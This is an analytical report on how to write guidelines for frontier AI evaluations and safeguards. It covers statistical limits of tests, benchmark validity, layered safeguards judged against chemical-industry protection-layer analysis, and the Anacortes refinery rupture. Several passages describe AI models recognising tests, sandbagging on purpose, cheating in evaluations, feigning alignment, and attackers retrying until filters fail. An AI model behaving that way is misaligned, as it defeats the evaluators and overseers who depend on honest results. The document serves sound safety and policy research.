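### What the network left out

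The network's guide covers existing automated tests, mostly tests of ability. The members excluded most of what a committee on frontier safety would want to know about: interpreting results, building new tests, agent tests, safeguard tests, tests of a model's tendencies, expert assessments and studies of human uplift.

Some of these gaps reflect priorities more than disagreement. The members chose automated tests because new evaluators will probably run them first, and the members may cover the other kinds later. Others have begun to fill several of the gaps. NIST's draft deals with interpretation. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft from August 2026, covers building new tests, with a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own aims. NIST asked for comments even on its definitions of testing, evaluation, verification and validation,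 so the basic vocabulary is apparently still open.

For agents, the network refers readers to the NIST draft, an example protocol from the evaluation group METR and two research papers. It considers many of its own practices suitable for agents too, but agents also need tools, a sandbox (an isolated computer environment) and "scaffolding" (the software that lets a model act in repeated steps), each of which can change the result. For uplift studies, the network refers readers to suggestions from RAND, an American research institute. NIST's draft on uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), came out only in November.

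The network names no outside guidance for testing tendencies or safeguards, although the AI Security Institute has published principles for evaluating safeguards. Tendency tests estimate how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as deceiving its user or ignoring an order to stop. They are directly relevant to loss of control.

The San Diego discussions suggest that agent tests, at least, fall outside the guide partly because the science is unsettled. Members agreed on the need to evaluate whole AI systems as well as models, but AISI reports that they had not settled on a method. They also disagreed about whether every evaluation needs a risk model, meaning an explanation of how the ability being tested could lead to real harm. That disagreement may be why the guide stops before interpretation, since a laboratory without a risk model can count correct answers but can't tell the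 ministry what the count means for hospitals.

NIST had shown similar caution in 2025, when it circulated an outline for a proposed standard on AI testing and asked readers to identify any content that was "not ready for standardization". Other drafting committees could usefully ask the same question.

### What a clean result can prove

Safety tests often end with no failures at all, and readers can easily draw too much from that. Suppose the laboratory sends 300 dangerous requests to a model and it refuses every one. If the true chance of failure on each request is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 refusals in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To get an upper bound with 95 per cent confidence, the evaluator finds the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

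**(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01**

The 300 refusals therefore support the claim that the model fails on no more than about 1 per cent of such requests. This bound is roughly three divided by the number of trials without a failure. The last column of the table shows how many failures a day each bound would still allow if a service received a million such requests a day.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day still possible |
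|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | About 100,000 |
| 300 | About 1% | About 10,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | About 1,000 |
| 300,000 | About 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 | About 10 |

One failure in 300 trials would raise the bound from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. The true rate could be far below these bounds, but the test wouldn't show it.

The calculation also assumes that each trial adds new information. If the laboratory ran its 300 trials by sending 30 requests ten times each, and the model nearly always responds to the same request in the same way, the laboratory has learned about only 30 requests. The bound for new requests would then be close to 10 per cent. The scoring also needs checking. If the judge detects only four in five failures, the bound rises from 1 per cent to 1.25 per cent. In a run of 300,000 trials, a judge that wrongly flags one trial in a thousand would produce about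 300 false alarms for people to read.

Evaluators can deal with all of these problems by counting more carefully, but careful counting can't show whether the trials resemble real use. Suppose one real request in a thousand comes from a skilled attacker who succeeds half the time. The model then fails on at least 1 request in 2,000. An evaluator who sampled only ordinary requests could run 300,000 trials without a failure and report an upper bound on the failure rate of 1 in 100,000, which would be fifty times too low. Another million trials of the same sort without a failure would lower the reported bound and make it even more misleading.

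A committee can already codify the arithmetic, the treatment of repeated requests and the checks on the judge, and it can require evaluators to describe where their requests came from. It can't yet tell them how to show that those requests resemble what users and attackers will send after release, because nobody has a general method for that. Unlike the engineers who sized emergency vents, evaluators can't check their predictions until people start using the model, and attackers will then change their methods in response to its defences.

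### How valid current benchmarks are

Evaluators often leave out even the steps they know how to do. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined construct validity in more than 400 published papers on language model benchmarks and found that only 16 per cent reported any statistics. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) repeats this figure in arguing for better methods, and warns most strongly against running statistical tests on an AI judge's raw scores without correcting for the judge's bias. In Ziosi and colleagues' terms, most of this is a failure to implement what people already agree on, so a guideline could help right away.

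NIST AI 800-3, a separate report on statistics from February 2026, shows what better analysis can add. It applies several methods to results from 22 frontier models on three common benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (mainly reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). NIST's summary, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the evaluator has seen only a sample of those questions. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a claim that one model "beats" another may be true for the benchmark but unproven for similar questions.

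The report also shows that similar average scores can come from different patterns of results. The models averaged about 83 per cent on two of the BIG-Bench tasks, one about reading simple tables and the other about judging whether arguments are logically valid. A model tended to get each table question consistently right or consistently wrong, but its results on a logic question varied more from one attempt to the next. NIST separated the two patterns with a generalized linear mixed model, a standard statistical technique that estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each AI model. The technique often gives narrower margins of error, but it depends on additional assumptions about the data.

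Another result was that the difficulty labels question writers had given to the GPQA-Diamond questions were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the AI models. Different things may be hard for people and for models, or the labels may have been poor. In either case, an evaluator who calls a set of questions "expert level" may not be measuring what the ministry understands by expertise. Better statistics revealed this problem, but they can't show which set of questions would predict how much a model could help with a real attack.

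### Models that recognise tests or hold back

Resemblance is even harder to establish when the model reacts to the test. A model may behave differently if the prompt suggests it is being evaluated, for example by presenting an implausibly convenient scenario. The network asks evaluators to search transcripts for remarks that show this awareness, report them and discuss how they might affect the result. The absence of such remarks proves little, since a model may react to signs of a test without mentioning them. How to measure awareness that a model doesn't mention is still a research question.

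A model can also score below its ability. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to check whether a low score reflects a lack of ability, a refusal or deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging. It expects that developers may increasingly have to consider abilities that undermine the assessments.

Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 programming tasks when the instructions present them as ordinary software work, but only 25 when the instructions mention a safety evaluation. An evaluator who used only the second wording would underestimate the model's ability by more than a third and could not detect the mistake from the score alone.

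A committee writing guidelines can ask evaluators to run some tasks under two or more framings and report any difference in the results. It can also ask them to scan for cheating, which the AI Security Institute found in all of its cyber capability evaluations in July. But these checks detect only problems that leave evidence, and no committee could yet write a test that proves a model wasn't deliberately underperforming.

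### Objections to the NIST draft

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the NIST draft measures the wrong thing even within its chosen scope, because it concentrates on accuracy and treats reliability as an extra. The researchers tested 14 models by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, usually with five attempts at each task. They scored the results on twelve measures of reliability, such as whether an agent behaves consistently and whether it can identify when it is likely to fail.

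Suppose two agents each average 70 per cent on the same 100 tasks. The first always fails the same 30, while the second has a 70 per cent chance of success each time it tries any task. If a hospital ran every task five times, the first agent would complete 70 of them all five times, but the second would complete only about 17 that consistently, because 0.7⁵ is about 0.17. The hospital could avoid giving the first agent the 30 tasks it fails, but the second could fail any task.

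The Princeton researchers found that agents' accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while their reliability improved only slightly. Agents often coped with technical faults such as a failed connection, but had trouble when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Some of the answer keys in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, were wrong, so an agent that was rightly confident looked overconfident. When the researchers used only verified tasks, almost every agent's score for predicting its own failures improved.

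They call their findings preliminary, used few benchmarks, and are recommending their own framework. Newer models may also do better. Still, the argument for repeated runs is convincing for any agent that will act without supervision. It applies less well to misuse, where an attacker who can try again may need only one success. NIST's draft presents the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and certainty. A better guideline would base the number on the purpose of the test and require repeated attempts whenever somebody intends to rely on an agent.

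The researchers also want firmer guidance on transparency. The draft lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice, but they consider it a prerequisite for judging safety. By reading transcripts of the customer service test, they found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which the final scores would not have shown. Civil society groups also sent comments, including EPIC's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

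### Drawing conclusions from imperfect tests

Companies have to make release decisions with the tests they have. The Frontier Model Forum describes three ways developers reason from test results to risk, and each depends on a different assumption.

A relative assessment compares a new model with an older one that the company has already judged safe enough to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, for instance, the company may conclude that it adds little biological risk. Fairly crude tests can be enough, because they only need to rank the two models correctly. But the comparison can't be relied on if the new model has gained a different kind of ability that the benchmarks don't cover, such as operating a computer. It is also of little use for the world's most capable model, which has no stronger predecessor to compare with.

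A bottleneck assessment tests for one ability that experts think the harm requires. In biology, the usual example is practical laboratory skill. The conclusion depends on the experts choosing the right bottleneck, and the dispute over why AI models gave novices so little measurable help in the laboratory shows how uncertain that choice can be.

In a threat simulation, people attempt a safe version of a large part of the attack, some with the model and some without. The evaluator doesn't have to assume that any one skill is decisive, but the simulation has to be realistic and large enough to detect an effect. Even the largest public trial in biology was too small to produce a clear result.

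The Forum describes a rough progression from the first method to the third as models become more capable, although developers often mix them. The easiest improvement for a drafting committee to make would be to have companies state which kind of reasoning they use and what would make it fail. A company could then no longer present a high benchmark score for a rival's released model as if it were evidence about a real attack.

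### A verdict for each kind of test

The five questions give quite different answers for the main kinds of evaluation.

| Question | Automated ability tests | Agent tests | Safeguard tests | Tests of tendencies | Uplift studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar results from independent teams? | Probably, with shared settings and scoring | Doubtful, since one agent can vary between runs | Doubtful, since attackers differ in skill | Unknown | Not yet shown |
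| Link to less harm? | Weak | Closer to real tasks, but unproven | Direct, but only for the attacks tried | Unproven | Closest, for the task studied |
| Conditions of failure known? | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Poorly | Mostly: small samples, older models, unrealistic tasks |
| Record of use? | Long | Growing | Growing | Short | A handful of trials |
| Slower than revision? | The procedure yes, the benchmarks no | Mostly no | The counting yes, the attacks no | No | The design yes, the results no |
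| Ready to codify | The full procedure, without a pass mark | Logs, repeated runs and secure test environments | Counting rules and a record of attacks tried | Disclosure of methods and signs of test recognition | Trial design and reporting |

Automated ability tests are ready for a proper guideline, and the two existing documents already contain most of it. The main addition should be a firm rule on reporting uncertainty, because few benchmark papers report it. The guideline should describe how to choose a benchmark and name current ones only in an appendix that is quick to replace.

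Guidance on agent tests should be narrower. Evaluators know that they should repeat runs, keep complete logs and isolate the test environment. The incident in which the AI Security Institute's test agents acted against real people is reason enough to require isolation. Evaluators don't yet know which scaffolding gives a fair measure of an agent's ability, so the guidance should leave that choice to them and require them to disclose it.

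Uplift studies are readier to be codified than their short record suggests, because they can draw on the long experience of randomised trials in medicine and the social sciences. A committee could codify control groups, sample-size calculations and publication of null results, while leaving open how well a laboratory exercise represents an attack. For tests of a model's tendencies, only disclosure is ready to be codified. A company that reports no deception in 10,000 trials has shown only how its model behaved in those trials. A guideline that accepted this result as proof of good behaviour would favour the models that are best at recognising a test.

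## Writing guidance on safeguards

When an evaluation shows that a model could help with a serious attack, the company has to decide whether its safeguards lower the risk enough to release the model. Chemical engineers make a similar decision with layer of protection analysis (LOPA), in which each protection layer they count lowers the calculated frequency of an accident. A layer that fails one time in ten lowers that frequency tenfold, so companies have a reason to count as many layers as they can.

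AI companies talk about layers too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes five families of safeguards: limiting what a model knows, training it to behave well, detecting misuse, controlling access, and helping outsiders to defend themselves. Developers typically combine several, but each "layer" is only an extra measure, with no estimate of how much protection it adds. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

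### What a layer needs before it earns credit

GE's *LOPA Workflow*, a software guide for analysts, gives four requirements for an independent protection layer and attributes them to IEC 61511, a standard for safety systems in the process industries. In plain terms, the layer must be:

- **specific**: able to stop the particular accident under study
- **independent**: unaffected by whatever started the accident or by the failure of another layer
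- **dependable**: reliable enough, with evidence, to support its claimed probability of failure
- **auditable**: open to inspection and testing

AIChE uses a longer list of seven attributes, including functionality and management of change. According to Primatech, functionality means that the layer works in real operating conditions and responds in time. Management of change is especially important in AI because developers often replace their models. For example, the Forum notes that probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity, generally need retraining for each new version.

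*Process Safety* (2017), a guide from the industrial insurer FM, has an example of independence between safeguards. A control system can open a vent valve to relieve the pressure in a vessel, and an operator can open the same valve by hand. The control system and the operator count as one layer of protection because a stuck valve defeats both. A separate relief valve counts as a second layer.

Analysts still make mistakes about dependencies between safeguards. Chambers and Pearson (2011), in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*, describe a second review of LOPA studies from British fuel depots. Companies had written these studies after detailed guidance came out, but the studies still treated dependencies inconsistently. Chambers and Pearson warn that a supposedly independent alarm may rely on the operator who is already watching the tank fill, or on the same shut-off valve as the ordinary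 alarm.

The numbers were often poorly supported too. One engineer used error probabilities that the company had always used, and didn't know where they came from. Other studies justified a low chance of ignition at a fuel depot with data from blowouts on offshore platforms. If AI guidance included a table of default failure rates, people would probably misuse it in the same way, and the rates would be based on less data.

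### Four AI safeguards against the four conditions

The table compares four common safeguards with the conditions for credit, using the example of a criminal who wants a model's help to attack a hospital's computers.

| Safeguard | Specific? | Independent? | Dependable? | Auditable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Partly | Not if the model's own behaviour is the threat | No stable failure rate | Partly |
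| Input and output filters | Yes | Partly, since they may share a base model or training examples | Only for the attacks tried | Yes |
| Account checks | No, they assess the user and not the request | Mostly | Unknown | Yes, within privacy limits |
| Human review | Yes, with trained reviewers | Not if a filter chooses what reviewers see | Varies with skill and workload | Yes |

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Whether it can be a protection layer depends on the threat model. If a criminal's request starts the accident, the model's refusal might stop it. If the accident starts with the model pursuing an aim of its own, its training has already failed, so the company can't also count that training as protection, just as a plant can't count an alarm that depends on a stuck tank gauge. Dependability is a problem in either case. The Forum reports that a small amount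 of harmful fine-tuning can undo refusal training, and that developers lack reliable ways to measure how well the training works.

Filters do better because a company can design one to detect attacks on hospitals, test it on a fixed set of requests and log every decision. However, some filters are a second copy of the model they protect, with instructions to look for harmful content, so both copies may well fail on the same requests. Filters that examine one exchange at a time can also miss misuse that shows only in a pattern across many exchanges.

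Account checks are the most independent of the four because they use different information, such as a user's identity and employer. But they can't show what a verified user will ask for, and a criminal may steal a verified account.

In the arrangement the Forum describes, human reviewers examine outputs that an automated classifier has flagged. If the classifier misses the hospital attack, no reviewer sees it, so human review adds no protection against that failure. In this respect it resembles the vent valve with two ways to open it. Reviewers can still correct the classifier's false alarms. To make human review a separate layer, the company could also send reviewers a random sample of unflagged traffic, but a sample would rarely catch a single attack in time.

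None of the four safeguards meets all the conditions, so none should get LOPA credit at present. This is a judgement about numerical claims, and the safeguards may still prevent a great deal of harm.

### How one shared cause undoes the multiplication

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a refusal-trained model, an input filter and an output filter each fail on one harmful request in ten. If their failures are independent, all three fail on 1 in 1,000 harmful requests (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

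Now suppose that 30 per cent of each layer's failures come from one shared cause, which defeats all three at once. The developer might have trained all of them on examples that omit hospital equipment. The calculation has four steps:

1. The shared cause occurs on 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 of requests.
2. On the other 0.97, each layer can still fail for its own reasons. These account for the remaining 0.07 of its failures, so the chance on each of those requests is 0.07 ÷ 0.97 ≈ 0.072.
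3. All three fail separately on 0.97 × 0.072³ ≈ 0.0004 of requests.
4. The joint failure rate is therefore 0.03 + 0.0004 ≈ 0.0304, or about 3 per cent.

This is thirty times the figure for independent layers, and further layers with the same weakness hardly help.

| Number of layers | Joint failure rate if independent | Joint failure rate with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.5% |
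| 3 | 0.1% | 3.04% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 3% |

Even a shared cause that produced only 1 per cent of each layer's failures would make the three layers fail together on about 2 requests in 1,000, double the figure for independent layers. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from underground experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, raises the same concern about protection barriers in general and suggests using barriers that rely on different physical measurements, technologies, signal paths or power sources. An AI company could similarly use filters with different base models, training examples and development teams, though it would still have to test whether they fail on different requests.

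### An attacker can try again

The gauge on a petrol tank sticks at a rate that has nothing to do with how good the automatic trip is. An attacker, by contrast, decides how often to challenge a safeguard, and can stop after one success. Suppose a filter fails once in 1,000 attempts, and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts gets through is:

**1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63 per cent**

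| Attempts | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

Real attempts are not independent. Someone who learns from each refusal may need far fewer than 1,000 attempts, though repeating the same blocked request may never work. Once one person finds a method that works, others can copy it, and the filter may then fail nearly every time until the company fixes it. An average failure rate doesn't show any of this, so a committee would learn more from how much effort a skilled tester needed to get past the filter and how long the company took to notice and respond.

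The calculation also shows why account checks can matter more than their own failure rate suggests. If the company suspends an account after ten blocked attempts, an attacker with one account has only about a 1 per cent chance of getting a request past the filter. An attacker with 100 accounts can make 1,000 attempts, which brings the chance back to 63 per cent. The filter and the account check each make the other more effective, so a company that assessed them separately would misjudge both.

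### Measurements of safeguards that fail together

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards on two small open models from 2023, using 100 harmful requests and automated attacks. They found that the obvious experiment answers the wrong question. A tester who attacks each safeguard separately will word the request differently each time, and so learns only which subjects an attacker can reach. To find out whether two layers fail together, the tester has to give both of them exactly the same input. Then, for two layers with failure rates p₁ and p₂:

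**joint failure rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))**

Here ρ is the correlation between the layers' failures, which is 0 when the layers are independent. With two failure rates of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.3, the formula gives 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.037, close to the 3.5 per cent in the two-layer example above. The formula doesn't describe a deployed system, where one layer can alter the input to the next, so the tester has to attack the whole system to see how it fails.

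When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested safeguards in combination, more attacks succeeded than the single-layer results had predicted, in every comparison precise enough to judge. Four of the seven safeguards almost never changed the model's response to an attack. The strongest, a separate classifier, cut the success rate of one type of attack from 74 to 3 per cent, but let through 19 per cent of a second type that needed far less computing effort. A safeguard's failure rate therefore depends on the attack, so a company could not look up a single figure for it in a table. The full stack also refused 83 per cent of harmless test requests, rather than the predicted 60 per cent, and few customers would tolerate either rate.

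The experiment did not establish why failures overlapped. Two runs of the same attack on an unprotected model had results that correlated at 0.62, and no pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation. Much of the overlap arose because the models complied with some harmful requests more readily than others. The models were also old, and the researchers deliberately chose a weakly protected one as their main target. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to current commercial systems, though the case for testing a whole system also applies to them.

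Some newer safeguards have done better. The Forum reports that classifiers from Anthropic held up through thousands of hours of human testing against "universal" attacks, which work on many different requests. It also warns that safeguards can become less effective after testing as attackers develop new ways around them.

There is less evidence about agents. According to *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), the closest earlier measurement of correlated safeguards covered only single exchanges with a chatbot. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which five coding agents, running 23 different models, wrote 48 versions of the same program. The versions often failed together, as human-written ones had in the experiments on N-version programming. The paper also cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. If so, using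 one company's AI model to check another's gives less protection than it seems to.

### Shared weaknesses in alignment techniques

Alignment techniques are ways of building or training a model so that it behaves as its developers intend. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, judged seven of them against seven conditions that could make them fail. These conditions include a sudden jump in AI ability and a model that pretends to share its developers' aims until it can act freely.

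Developers can add training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model to current models with little effort, but these three techniques share five of the seven weaknesses. A company that used all three could easily describe them as three layers of protection, even though one early deceptive tendency in the model might defeat them all.

Other combinations look better in theory, such as debate with representation engineering. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which may expose a deceptive model. Representation engineering directly alters a model's internal patterns of activity, and doesn't depend on a human's ability to evaluate the model's answers. The only definite weakness the two share in Dung and Mai's table is that good behaviour learned in training may not carry over to new situations. That weakness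 affects six of the seven techniques, and it is still unclear whether debate works in practice.

These ratings come from reasoning, not experiments. They record that a technique could fail under some condition, but not how often. The table and the text are also inconsistent in places. For example, the table rates iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but the text says it may be prone to both. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and leave out monitoring and other safeguards that operate after training. A committee shouldn't adopt their ratings, but it could borrow the format and have each company fill in a grid that pairs its own safeguards with the conditions that might defeat several of them at once.

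### Quantitative models of AI risk

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, has tried to calculate the risk directly. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) argue that companies now apply safeguards when a model passes a capability threshold but don't measure the resulting risk, so they can't know how much the safeguards reduce it.

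Their models multiply four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. For an invented example, take 100 criminal groups that each make ten attempts a year, with a 2 per cent success rate and average damage of $500,000:

**100 × 10 × 0.02 × $500,000 = $10 million a year**

A safeguard that halves the criminals' success rate cuts the expected damage from $10 million to $5 million. If the criminals respond by trying twice as often, the expected damage returns to $10 million. A safeguard test alone would show only the lower success rate, so the risk model is useful even when its inputs are rough.

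*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how analysts estimate the factors in a risk model. They choose a scenario, break it into steps, and estimate the risk without AI. They then pick test scores that indicate what an AI model can do, ask experts how those abilities would change each factor, and combine the answers in a computer simulation. The method can represent a shared cause, such as an attacker's skill, as one factor that influences several steps, which is better than multiplying the steps' probabilities as if the steps were independent.

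SaferAI built nine models of cyberattacks, and in seven of them the AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk. But human experts, nine in all, supplied estimates for only one of these models. For the others, the researchers used language models to simulate experts, and one person checked the results for implausible values. In the one scenario with both kinds of estimates, the language models gave a lower total risk than the humans did, with less uncertainty. Collecting human estimates can take up to a month of part-time work for one scenario, so most companies would be tempted to use language models instead.

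The models also don't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although easier attacks would presumably attract more people. They probably understate risk where rare events cause most of the damage, and they are biased towards kinds of attack that have happened before. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet. Their better argument for publishing the numbers is that experts can see from precise figures exactly where they disagree. A guideline could recommend such models for comparing safeguards and choosing what to test next, provided that companies don't present the output as proof that their safeguards are sufficient.

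### The case for layers without failure rates

An added layer prevents some harm whenever it catches something the others miss, even if nobody can yet measure how well it works. In the shared-cause example, the second layer cut the overall failure rate from 10 to 3.5 per cent, even though the two layers had a common weakness.

Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, defend layered safeguards on broader grounds. Probabilistic analysis works best when analysts can list what might go wrong and estimate how often, but with new AI systems and attackers who adapt, they often can't do either. Engineers in other fields have long handled such uncertainty with measures that don't need precise probabilities, such as safety margins, gradual release, barriers that contain damage, and designs that go into a safe state when something unexpected happens. Gutfraind and Bier point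 to a catalogue of more than 100 such strategies.

Their evidence for AI is thin. One study applied the catalogue to an AI system that sometimes made up answers, and rated 15 per cent of the strategies as highly promising and new to the project, but it didn't test whether those strategies improved security. A company also can't use qualitative methods to work out when it has done enough, which is the question Murray and colleagues want to answer. Gutfraind and Bier accept that organisations should move towards probabilities as data accumulate, so the two groups disagree mainly about how soon probabilities will be worth using.

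A company without reliable failure rates can still choose sensibly between safeguards by asking what each would add to those it already has. Suppose its existing filter misses 10 per cent of harmful requests. One candidate for a second filter misses only 5 per cent, but the existing filter misses all of those too, so the pair would still miss 5 per cent. Another candidate misses 20 per cent, independently of the existing filter, so that pair would miss only 2 per cent. A guideline that ranked safeguards by their individual scores would recommend the wrong one. Dung and Mai similarly argue for prioritising research on techniques with unusual weaknesses, even if they fail more often.

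### A record for each safeguard

A committee can already specify what a company should write down about each safeguard. The entries below are for an imaginary output filter.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Stop the model from giving unvetted users working code for attacks on hospital systems |
| Not covered | Vetted users, and copies of the model outside the company's servers |
| Dependencies | Same base model and training examples as the input filter; relies on the account service to identify vetted users |
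| Response time | Blocks the answer before the user receives it |
| Outside tests | Two firms, 40 working days, with full knowledge of the design; separate results for the filter and the whole system |
| Known failures | Date, general cause, time to detection, and any other layers that failed on the same request |
| Retest when | The company changes the model, the filter, the tools or the users who have access |

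The entry on dependencies would be new for many companies and is probably the most valuable. Whoever fills it in has to ask what would happen to the other safeguards if this one failed. Companies will miss some dependencies, as happened at the fuel depots, but an outside reader can challenge a written list.

The Forum's report is a good starting point for guidance on outside testing. It describes testing safeguards one at a time, to locate weaknesses, and in combination, to see how the system behaves. It also notes that many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect attackers to have. A committee could recommend both practices and add a rule that testers report how much time and access they had. Internal teams should test too, but the Forum acknowledges that they may have blind spots.

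Companies should also set up their logs to detect shared failures. In many systems, a request that the input filter blocks never reaches the later layers, so nobody learns whether those layers would have caught it. During tests, companies can run every layer on every request and record each decision separately. This needs no new science, and it lets them measure the correlation that the two-layer formula requires.

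Publishing failures in full could help attackers. The chemical industry has a partial answer, since AIChE restricts its current database of LOPA values to employees of CCPS member companies. AI developers could share detailed failure records with each other and with government institutes, and publish only the number of failures, their general causes and the time taken to fix them. However, independent researchers couldn't check the details.

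AI has some precedents for such records. The Forum cites an Anthropic report on the safeguards for its Claude 4 models, which explained the design, why the company considered the remaining risk low, and the conditions it had to maintain for the safeguards to stay effective. The last part corresponds to management of change, and a guideline should list it by name as part of the record.

### Codify the records and tests, but not the credit

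| Question | Safeguard records | Outside testing | LOPA-style credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar results from independent teams? | Probably for purpose and design, less so for dependencies | Doubtful, since testers differ in skill | Unlikely |
| Link to less harm? | Indirect, through weaknesses that others can find | Direct, but only for the attacks tried | None shown for AI |
| Conditions of failure known? | Mostly: missing, vague or outdated entries | Partly: new attacks and unrealistic conditions | Yes: shared causes and persistent attackers, both common in AI |
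| Record of use? | Short | Growing | Long in chemical plants, almost none in AI |
| Slower than revision? | The headings yes, the entries no | The procedure yes, the attacks no | No, because each new model or attack changes the rates |
| Ready to codify? | Yes | Yes, without a pass rate | No |

The evidence is weakest on whether safeguards reduce harm. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that the real-world effectiveness of companies' safety frameworks remains largely untested. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists deciding which safeguards are sufficient against cyber risk as one of the tasks firms face. A guideline can make those decisions easier to examine, but it can't yet specify which safeguards are sufficient.

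A committee might make an early exception for simple limits on what a model can reach. A coding agent on a machine with no network connection can't send stolen files over the internet, however it was trained or prompted. An engineer can inspect the machine, and the protection doesn't rely on another model's judgement. It covers only a narrow threat, and the company would still have to show that nobody can reconnect the machine without approval. But it is a protection layer in nearly the sense chemical engineers mean, and committees could use it to learn how to give safeguards credit before they try to do so for filters.

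## Setting limits when data are thin

A company that tests its model and records every safeguard still needs a limit, such as a threshold of capability or computing power, to know when to stop. Engineers have set limits on thin data before. Oil refiners set one just below the conditions in which they knew equipment had failed, and in 2010 a heat exchanger that they believed was within the limit burst and killed seven people. Boilermakers started with a much larger safety margin than they could justify and reduced it over most of a century.

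### A curve beneath the known failures

Hot hydrogen can damage steel from the inside. Hydrogen atoms enter the metal and react with its carbon to form methane, whose molecules are too large to escape. The trapped gas opens tiny fissures, which join into cracks over several years.

In 1949 George Nelson gathered refineries' experience of this damage and plotted it on a chart of temperature against hydrogen partial pressure, the part of the total pressure that comes from hydrogen. Each type of steel has its own curve. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil industry's trade association, published the curves as Recommended Practice 941 in 1970. The eighth edition, *Steels for Hydrogen Service at Elevated Temperatures and Pressures in Petroleum Refineries* (2016), still states that the steels it covers resist hydrogen attack within the given limits.

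The curves rest on weaker evidence than their smooth shape suggests. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Catastrophic Rupture of Heat Exchanger* (2014), a federal investigation of the 2010 accident, explains that nobody found Nelson's original data after his death. Companies have since added cases voluntarily, on a form where they enter a single hydrogen pressure to represent years of varying operation. In a later safety alert, the Board notes that the curves run beneath the reported failures. The curves therefore mark where companies had reported damage, and engineers treat all conditions below them as safe.

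### The rupture at Anacortes

On 2 April 2010, workers at the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington, were restarting a bank of heat exchangers after cleaning. An exchanger in the neighbouring bank, which was already running, burst and released hot naphtha, a flammable oil product, which caught fire. The written procedure called for one outside operator, but leaks during these restarts had become so routine that six more people were there to help, and all seven died.

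The exchanger was nearly forty years old and had a carbon steel shell. Its temperature and pressure had stayed within rated limits, but hydrogen had cracked the steel along the welds. In its twin, which didn't burst, one crack ran more than halfway round the shell and over a third of the way through the wall.

Nobody at Tesoro knew where the exchanger sat on Nelson's chart, because the refinery had no thermometers between the exchangers. The company's corrosion experts relied on the design conditions, 504°F (262°C) and 291 pounds per square inch of hydrogen, and concluded that the steel was not susceptible. The Board's investigators estimated the real conditions with a computer model, using plant data from 2007 to 2010. They found that the hottest damaged weld had run just below the carbon steel curve and the coldest up to 120°F (67°C) below it. One section had at times run above the curve,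 but it had a stainless steel lining and showed no damage.

The Board concluded that the carbon steel curve was inaccurate and that nobody could rely on it to prevent failures. It had learned of at least eight other refinery incidents in which damage reportedly occurred below the curve. API itself had warned in a 2008 technical report that engineers should not expect a simple boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, and that the curves gave less protection as companies ran equipment closer to them to save money.

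The Board asked API to make companies verify actual operating conditions and use more resistant steels wherever feasible. It also wanted API to ban carbon steel above 400°F (204°C) and 50 pounds per square inch of hydrogen.

### Why a lack of reports proved so little

A region of the chart may have no reported failures because the steel there is sound, or because few vessels operate there, inspectors miss the damage or companies don't report it. Hydrogen attack is hard to find because the cracks can be microscopic and confined to small areas, and few inspectors have the skill to detect them. Nobody had ever inspected the two exchangers at Anacortes for it. Tesoro had not formally reported even the fatal rupture to API when the Board published its findings.

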